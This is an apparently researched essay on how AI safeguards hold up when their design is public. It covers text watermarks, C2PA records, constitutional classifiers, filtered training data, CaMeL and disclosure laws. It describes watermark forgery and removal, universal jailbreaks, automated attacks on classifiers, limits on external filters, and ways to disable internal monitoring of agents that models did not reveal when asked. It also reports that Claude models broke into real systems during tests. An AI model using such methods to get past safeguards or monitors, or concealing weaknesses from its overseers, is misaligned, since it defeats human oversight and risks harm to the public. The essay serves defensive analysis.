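Limiting how many checks each account can make is a compromise. Suppose that removing a watermark from one picture takes 10,000 checks and each account may make 100 a day. An attacker with one account would need 100 days, while a reader checking a single news photograph would not reach the limit. An attacker with 100 accounts would need only a day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. It also does not stop attacks that need no feedback, such as the generic ones that removed several of the watermarks Bulychev and colleagues tested.

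Anthropic has kept its text detector closed, which denies attackers this feedback but also prevents teachers and editors from checking a suspicious passage. Laws that require public detectors give developers less choice about this.

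## How safeguards hold up when their design is public

Some developers have published a safeguard's design and let outsiders attack it. Of the terms in the formula for what secrecy adds, these tests measure only *I*, the success rate of informed attackers. Secrecy cannot lower attackers' success rate by more than *I*, so a developer whose safeguard stops nearly all informed attackers has almost nothing to gain by hiding its design.

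### A watermark with a public method

SynthID's text watermark is the best-documented example. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it picks each word through a knockout tournament. The model draws candidate words from its usual probabilities and pairs them off. A secret key, combined with the last few words, gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Winners advance to another round with new scores until one word is left. Most of the published experiments used 30 rounds.

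Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0. In a single round, "large" wins only if the model draws it twice, so the probability of "big" rises from 50% to 75%. In another context the scores may be reversed, or they may be equal, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original 50% probability.

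The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the scores of the words in a text and averages them:

Score(*x*) = (1 / *mT*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *g*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *T* is the number of words, *m* the number of rounds, and *g*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>) the score in round *ℓ* of the word at position *t*. The value *r*<sub>*t*</sub> comes from the key and the preceding words. An unmarked text averages about one half. With 200 words and 30 rounds there are 6,000 scores, and if they are independent, an unmarked text will stay within about 0.013 of one half 95% of the time. A marked text can therefore stand out with a very small excess. If the model has little choice about what to write, as with a short factual answer, there is hardly any excess to find.

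Google tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic by sending a random share of requests to a model that watermarked its answers and an equal share to one that did not. Over about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, which chance could easily explain, so users did not find the watermarked answers worse. But outsiders who study a watermark may want to detect, forge or remove it, and a design that resists one of these attacks can fail against another.

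### Detecting a watermark without the key

A fingerprinting test found SynthID's text watermark on an open model, so the watermark is not undetectable in the strict sense. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a watermark can be undetectable even when its method is completely public. In their method, the model writes normally until the text contains enough unpredictable choices. The method then feeds that passage and a key into a pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that look random to anyone without the key, and uses those numbers to make the model's later choices.

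The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, the watermark is undetectable in the strict sense. It also can't noticeably lower the quality of the answers, because anyone who could tell that the marked answers were worse could detect the watermark.

Because of this guarantee, the owner's detector is certain to work only on text with enough unpredictability, and the amount it needs grows with the square root of the text's length. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also prove that a user who can dictate how an answer begins can remove any undetectable watermark, so an outsider may be able to remove a watermark they could not detect. In 2024 Christ and Gunn published a method that keeps the watermark undetectable and lets it survive random changes to a fixed share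 of the text, though someone trying to remove it does not have to make changes at random.

Detection is the least serious of the three worries for most AI developers. Google and Anthropic have both announced their text watermarks, so an outsider who finds one learns only what the company has already said.

### Forging a watermark

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) asked whether an attacker could imitate a watermark using only watermarked outputs. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed the attacker knew every setting except the key. The attacker could send requests and read the answers but had no access to the detector. All the watermarks they studied were of the Red-Green type.

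The attack estimated which words the key favoured without recovering the key itself. For less than $50 in fees, the attacker could then produce any number of natural-looking texts, more than 80% of which the detector accepted as the developer's own. On long texts marked with the leading variant, a popular rewording program almost never removed the watermark by itself, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when it also used the estimate. No other method that Jovanović and colleagues tried reached 25%.

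These watermarks fail Carlini and colleagues' condition that queries must reveal nothing about the secret, because each marked answer reveals a little about what the key does. Hiding the method would solve only part of the problem. The developer would still be sending every customer evidence about the key, and fingerprinting could reveal several of the watermark's settings.

Designers can make forgery harder by letting more of the preceding text affect which words the key favours. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a forger has 50,000 sortings to learn if only the previous word counts, and as many as 125 trillion if the previous three count. But changing one word then disturbs the detector's count at four positions instead of two, which makes the watermark easier to remove. Jovanović and colleagues mainly attacked a variant that its designers had recommended as the best compromise.

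SynthID's text watermark favours words in a different way, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that stealing, forgery and removal are open problems for watermarks of this general kind. *DITTO* (2025) reports that imitation by distillation is highly effective against SynthID and also succeeded on a Red-Green watermark, which has a quite different design. If an imitator does not need a separate method for each design, hiding the design will not stop the imitation.

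Changing the key forces a forger to start again. It doesn't make the old key harmless, because the developer must keep checking for it to recognise older texts, and a forger can pass off new text as old. A text watermark is therefore weak evidence against a developer if someone wants to embarrass it, for example by putting its mark on abusive messages.

### Removing a watermark

The best-known theoretical result on watermark removal comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse.

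An efficient attacker can turn a watermarked answer into one that is at least as good and very probably unmarked, if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an answer to a given request is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other.

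This is largely because a detector that rarely flags innocent writers' work can flag only a small share of the good answers to a request. If it flags 1% of them, an attacker who moves at random among the good answers for long enough will end at an unflagged one about 99% of the time. This holds however the watermark works, and the attacker needs neither the key nor the name of the method. Hiding the method therefore cannot protect a watermark from an attacker who meets the two assumptions.

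Zhang and colleagues tried the idea on three published text watermarks. In the table, a score above 1.645 means the detector would flag the text at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| **Red-Green** | 6.24 | 1.63 |
| **Unigram** (one fixed set of favoured words) | 8.21 | 1.46 |
| **EXP** (preserves the model's probabilities on average) | 3.54 | 0.75 |

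In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the original texts did only slightly better than the altered ones. A careful developer would set the threshold well above 1.645 to avoid false accusations, and that higher threshold would make removal even easier.

The theorem's importance depends on what the attacker wants. The attack produces another answer of the same quality, but its meaning may differ. That is good enough for a student who needs any essay that will earn the same grade, but less useful to someone who has to preserve a particular text or picture. The theorem also does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which withstand only a specified set of changes. These can still keep AI text out of training data or make cheating less convenient. Zhang and colleagues expect watermarks to become easier to remove as models improve, because better models will judge quality better.

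Everyday rewording tools are less effective at removing watermarks. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested several ways of rewording SynthID's marked text, and the best succeeded on only 14% of samples. But it counted a success only if the text's watermark score fell below one half. If that score is the average in Dathathri and colleagues' formula, about half of ordinary human texts would also score above that threshold, so 14% probably understates how often rewording made the watermark useless. Diaa and colleagues trained models specifically for rewording and did far better against similar watermarks.

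### Signed records of origin

A developer can also label its output openly. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a specification for attaching a record of origin to a file. The record might include the name of the image generator that made a picture and the date it was made. The software computes a short code from the picture, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture, it no longer matches the code, and if someone changes the record, the signature is no longer valid.

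Everything except the private key is public, including the detector. Under the usual assumptions about digital signatures, a forger who collects a million signed files is no closer to signing one of their own. Text watermarks lack this property. It also lets a developer allow everyone to check as many files as they like without worrying that attackers will learn from the answers.

Forgers can still try to get somebody else to sign a false record. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates. It could replace the keys and leave the published system as it was, which is the kind of remedy Kerckhoffs wanted.

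Removing a signed record from a picture takes no skill. The record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites delete it on upload. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence of where a picture came from, although a valid one is good evidence. For this reason, Google puts both a signed record and a SynthID watermark on some of its AI pictures. The watermark may remain after the record is gone, and the record is much harder to forge.

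### Classifiers whose testers knew the design

A classifier has no key in the ordinary sense, so it might do badly once people know how it works. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, that guard a model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic had a language model write training examples from those rules.

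The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and told them how it was built. About 183 of them made a serious attempt. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and each report could earn up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports after roughly 4,720 hours of work, but none described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

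If none of 183 attackers succeeds, the true success rate of attackers like them is probably below 1.6%, so hiding the design could not have lowered it by more than that. This estimate is rough and applies only to this goal and this amount of effort, and many testers did get answers to some of the questions.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a classifier that refuses that much is naturally hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, this time to guard against chemical weapons requests. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

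In February 2025, when the paper was already public, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration version. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak, and another had something close to one. So a few skilled people could defeat a system whose design they could read about, but most of the participants could not. Nobody ran the same contest with people who didn't know the design, so the results can't show whether the paper helped the winners.

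Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect the system, and Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. Testers therefore had to send every attempt to Anthropic and wait for the result. This arrangement also exposed a bug that secrecy about the classifier would not have fixed. One tester's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the tester had come across a bug that let a little text through after the classifier had triggered.

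### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in the original design. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. The new design evaluates the answer together with the request. To save money, it runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier.

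In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

An attacker can do very little with a published formula like this, because the numbers that go into it come from inside Claude, where nobody outside Anthropic can see them.

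Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost (original = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original design** | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
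| **Request and answer judged together** | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| **Two stages** | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| **Two stages with probe** | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the last system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The savings are beyond doubt, but the improvement in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have expected to find between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

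Some attackers were stronger than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. AISI believes that its automated attack, which relies only on whether each input is blocked, was the first of its kind to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. These attackers made progress by recording which inputs were blocked, which they could have done without a published description of the design.

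### Publishing what a classifier is supposed to block

After restoring access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers were meant to stop. The list sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of many security professionals' jobs, but Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to identify those professionals. The classifiers allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, and are not meant to block benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw.

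The list reveals the developer's intentions but not the classifier itself. A criminal already knows that Anthropic does not want to help with ransomware, and the list does not show where the classifier makes mistakes. An honest security engineer learns more from it, because it helps distinguish deliberate refusals from errors worth reporting. Anthropic also says that it set Fable 5's safeguards to block a wider margin of harmless requests than those of earlier models.

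The same post proposes a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, but one that does so today rates zero because every scanner can find the flaw.

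The last of the four, discoverability, concerns the secrecy of the attack rather than the safeguard. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. This is a reasonable guide to what needs fixing first. But a reporter who stays quiet cannot stop someone else from finding the same technique, and a technique that takes a specialist months may take a machine much less time.

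### When machines do the red-teaming

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated attack system with the human participants in the bug bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Both worked on the same eight questions across three generations of classifier. The automated system did better than the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

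The comparison does not show how often the classifiers failed, because a system can beat the best human entry without getting a complete answer to anything. Anthropic also has not published how much information the automated system had about the classifiers it attacked, or whether it could see their scores. If it could see the scores, part of its advantage came from information that outsiders lack; otherwise, outsiders with a similar system might do equally well.

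The outside study *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The two models resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted after each response.

These results weaken the older evidence for public designs, because a figure such as 1,736 hours of human effort means less when machines can do better in two days. They do not strengthen the case for secrecy, at least against attacks that learn mainly from the system's responses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) concedes that the company cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

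### A theoretical limit on external filters

Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They consider a filter that sits outside a language model, inspects each request, and has less computing power than the model. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but it can be solved only through a long, fixed series of steps.

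A filter that can run only 10,000 steps per request cannot read a message hidden in a puzzle that takes a million steps to solve, but a model that can run a million steps can. Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which attackers can easily write harmful requests that no filter limited in this way can tell apart from harmless ones. They prove a similar result for filters that inspect answers. Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions.

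The theorem covers every efficient filter at once, including secret ones. An attacker in this position does not need to know which filter the developer uses, so hiding it achieves nothing. But the theorem shows only that such models exist, not that today's chatbots are among them or that many real attackers could exploit the gap.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come entirely from filters with no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has that access. It takes very little computation itself but uses the results of the model's much larger computation, so the theorem does not apply to it in the same way. This gives a theoretical reason to prefer probes, besides the practical one that they need little computation, though it does not prove that they are safe.

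### Lists

Word lists and content-matching filters lose more from disclosure than any other safeguard. Anyone who has the list can test messages privately and send only a version they know will pass, so the developer sees no failed attempts to investigate. A list of content fingerprints is vulnerable in the same way if the attacker also has the program that computes them. The Copilot and NeuralHash cases showed how people can obtain such lists and programs.

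A safeguard whose design is public still gives some protection, because not everyone looks up the design. Suppose a filter catches 90% of forbidden messages from people who have not seen its list and none from people who have. If one sender in ten has seen the list, the filter still catches 81% of forbidden messages. The free antivirus program ClamAV, for example, publishes both its code and its list of known malicious files. It still catches copies of old malware, since most people who pass on an infected file do not know it is infected.

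The remaining tenth may be the people who matter most. A filter that catches careless people is useful against spam and swearing, where each message does little harm and most of the harm comes from the total. It is a poor defence against a rare and determined attacker, and keeping the list secret only delays that attacker.

### Safeguards with no secret to lose

Developers can also choose measures that would work just as well if the attacker knew everything about them, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They identified this text using a word list and then a classifier. Both are weak against an opponent who can adapt to them, but here they ran before the model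 existed, so no user could reword anything to get past them.

O'Brien and colleagues then assumed the best-informed possible attacker, one who has the model's weights and can retrain it. The models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed at least ten times sooner. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

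The protection fails if an attacker pastes documents containing the missing information into a conversation, or lets the model search for them, because the model can use what it reads. The method therefore suits knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It doesn't stop requests that need only general skill, such as writing a fraudulent email, because removing that skill would ruin the model. The experiments also used fairly small models, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge.

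Another measure is to limit what an AI agent can do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues present a system called CaMeL that does this. Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting notes to a colleague, but somebody has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to a stranger as well. Most defences try to recognise the hidden instruction. CaMeL is designed so that the instruction has no effect even when it isn't recognised.

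It does this by dividing the work between two models and ordinary software. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads the notes. The other model reads the notes but cannot send email or use any other tool. The software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules. For example, a rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted document. An attacker who has read the whole design still can't get the second model to send anything.

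On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL therefore makes an agent somewhat less useful, and someone has to write its rules. The guarantees also don't prevent a hidden instruction from making a summary of the notes misleading, because writing a summary requires no forbidden action. And because CaMeL treats the user as trusted, it does not stop a user who wants to cause harm, which is the problem classifiers are meant to address.

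### The safeguards compared

The table assumes that attackers know the complete design but have none of the secrets in the second column.

| Safeguard | What must stay secret | What survives disclosure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text watermark with a public method** | The key | Recognition of copied or lightly edited text, but little protection against determined forgery or removal | Attacks by Jovanović and colleagues and *DITTO*, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues |
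| **Undetectable watermark** | The key | Outsiders cannot notice it, but they may still be able to remove it | Proof by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, if one-way functions exist |
| **Signed record (C2PA)** | The signing key | Protection against forgery, but none against stripping | The security of standard digital signatures |
| **Classifier** | Weights and thresholds | Protection against most human attackers, but less against experts and automated attacks | Red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's comparison with automated attacks |
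| **Word list or content-matching filter** | The list, and the program that computes any fingerprints | Protection against people who do not check the list | The exposed Copilot and NeuralHash filters |
| **Filtered training data** | Nothing | Resistance even to attackers who retrain the model, unless they supply the missing information | Retraining tests by O'Brien and colleagues |
| **Restricted agent (CaMeL)** | Nothing | Hidden instructions cannot trigger forbidden actions | Design guarantees, and 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed |

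## What developers withhold and what the law requires them to disclose

Developers' safety documents usually name a safeguard's mechanisms but leave out the details. Anthropic's are especially useful for studying this practice because the company discloses when it has removed text and explains why.

### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections the company introduced in May 2025 to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and manual vetting of customers Anthropic exempts from blocking. The company also pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and says it can often fix a weakness in a classifier within ten days.

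Anthropic also admits some weaknesses. In its public challenge, the people who got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions needed about 50 hours on average. But its deployed classifiers are smaller than the ones in the challenge and have to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to get past. Anthropic also says its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help from the model.

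According to Anthropic, the full internal version contains more proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that may change. Only the risk of helping attackers is a security reason for withholding text. Readers cannot tell how much was withheld for each reason, so they cannot judge from the redactions how far Anthropic relies on secrecy for protection.

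Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives two reasons for redactions. The company removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and it removes commercially sensitive text unless publishing it would bring the public a comparable benefit. Anthropic repeated both reasons in its 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. A later Anthropic report uses almost the same words but drops "directly". The change may be only stylistic, but it could let the company withhold more, since almost any detail about a safeguard might indirectly help someone misuse a model.

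As worded, the policy weighs secrecy for commercial reasons, but not for security reasons, against the public benefit of disclosure. Swire's model calls for weighing both, because a detail that helps attackers a little may help defenders more.

Anthropic shows the full text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read in an earlier report but that the public version leaves out. The public has to trust METR's judgement about such passages, but does not have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

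Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, redacts an entire appendix and omits the appendix's title from the table of contents. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a section on publication and redactions.

A reader who knows that something is missing still can't judge how important it is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section called "Redaction scope and transparency", but it leaves out one incident completely. Anthropic had asked Claude to review a draft, with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude considered the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair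 but published the report without the incident.

### A secret kept from the model

The August report is more open about how Anthropic monitors AI agents inside the company, where the possible attacker is the model itself. It describes which traffic the monitors read, how much of it they sample and how often they miss problems (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A second filtering stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

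Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It asked several of its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none mentioned these methods. This is an unusually direct test of whether an attacker could guess a secret, but a model that intended to exploit a weakness would have good reason not to mention it. A METR employee who tested the system found several new vulnerabilities, though none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about.

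### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for biological risks. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides how dangerous the answer would be. OpenAI also publishes the general layout of its safeguard, which is roughly what an informed attacker would want to know first, but it keeps the trained classifiers private.

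Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, 2025) is less specific. It lists measures the company may use, such as safety training, account moderation, jailbreak detection and bug bounties, but does not describe how any of them works. This does not prove that Google is more secretive, because a framework sets out policy for future models, while a system card describes a specific model about to be released.

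Developers disclose less about safeguards that failed. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. The largest of those failures involved classifiers that were not running.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

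The Next Web explains that a flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. The classifiers therefore left no record to review later. Many of the vendors also screened too little to keep out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

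| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own teams** | 757 | Not stated |
| **Deliberate red-teaming** | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| **Everyone else** | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations whose content might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

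This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like ordinary work. Even if 30 randomly chosen transcripts contain nothing alarming, up to about one in ten of the rest still could. The review's reliability also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

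The episode can be read as a success for secrecy. People who wanted to build a weapon did not know that a contractor's job would get them past the classifiers, so they had no reason to apply for one. But a contractor who already had access could have discovered the gap by asking a forbidden question, unless Claude itself refused to answer.

It can also be read as a failure, because outsiders could not report a problem they did not know about. A contractor who received a dangerous answer might have assumed the platform was supposed to work that way. In its February report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company now says it had overlooked the human-feedback platforms, and it has changed that rating to low.

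In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic alerted the company to a second incident on the same platforms, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks.

The two readings are compatible. Secrecy may have kept attackers away from the gap while also helping it last for eleven months. But neither reading is a strong argument about design secrecy, because Anthropic had published the classifiers' design before the gap opened. Outsiders did not know where the classifiers were running, and even a perfect description of the design would not have shown that they were switched off.

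An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems might have found the gap. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, has been able to request an external review of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic thinks discovering the gap makes it more likely that there are other undiscovered problems like it, and says it disclosed the gap partly so that other developers would check for the same mistake.

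### Telling only the testers

A developer can also disclose its safeguards only to a few trusted outsiders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such an arrangement with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI. Anthropic gave them details of the safeguards' architecture, a list of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests the classifiers should block. They could test prototypes before release, see the classifiers' scores directly, and compare protected models with unprotected ones.

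The testers found various weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but one jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguard because a patch would have stopped only that attack and not related ones. Anthropic got this benefit of outside review without publishing the details, but would have lost it by keeping the design fully secret.

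Anthropic says the documents helped testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". This suggests that knowing a design helps skilled attackers, if only by saving them time. But no equally skilled group worked without the documents, so the size of the gain is unknown. In thezvi's reading of the August 2026 report, AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. Either AISI's knowledge of the classifiers or its staff's skill could explain this. AISI's automated attack succeeded using only the classifiers' verdicts.

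Confidential testing also has drawbacks. The arrangement is voluntary, and the public learns mainly what the developer and the testers choose to report. Unprotected models can cause problems outside the company too. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests run in other organisations' environments. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow best practices.

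### What California and the EU require

Three laws now limit what developers can keep secret. Two of them concern marks on AI output, and the third covers safety documents.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free public tool that can detect it. The law does not cover text.

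Under SB 942, developers cannot hide that they mark images, and they largely cannot hide whether the detection tool finds the mark in a particular picture. They do not have to publish the key. They may also limit access to the tool in response to demonstrable security risks, which could include its use by people trying to remove marks. The hidden mark must be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, so an attacker has fewer possible methods to guess from.

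Article 50 of the EU AI Act goes further by covering text. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

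The article does not specify who must be able to detect the mark. A voluntary code of practice is meant to fill in such details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, signatories would provide a free interface or a public detector, and would combine several marking techniques because none is sufficient alone. A text detector that only its owner can use, like Anthropic's, would not comply. But companies would not have to reveal their keys, so a watermark like SynthID's could comply.

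California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they reduce these risks and use outside assessors. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

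SB 53 therefore does more to stop developers from hiding the fact that they redacted something than to stop them from keeping a safeguard's design secret. Its permitted grounds for redaction are broad enough to cover most technical details of a classifier. Anthropic says its risk reports are not designed to meet every legal requirement and that it addresses SB 53 separately, so the redacted appendix in the February report is not evidence of a violation.

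| Law | What it requires developers to reveal | What they can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 942** | That images, video and audio carry a mark, and whether a given file has one | The key and many details of the method |
| **Article 50** | That output, including text, carries a detectable mark | The key and many details of the method |
| **SB 53** | The general approach to catastrophic risks, and the nature of any redactions | Sensitive details of the design, thresholds and individual verdicts |

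SB 53 would probably not have forced Anthropic to disclose the gap in its classifiers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition mainly covers actual harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption presumably covers statements by a developer that did not know its classifiers were off.

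None of the three laws requires a developer to tell users when a misuse classifier has flagged them. Developers can therefore hide the verdicts of silent safeguards such as Claude's self-assessment. However, a developer that marks its generated images must let the public check images for the mark.
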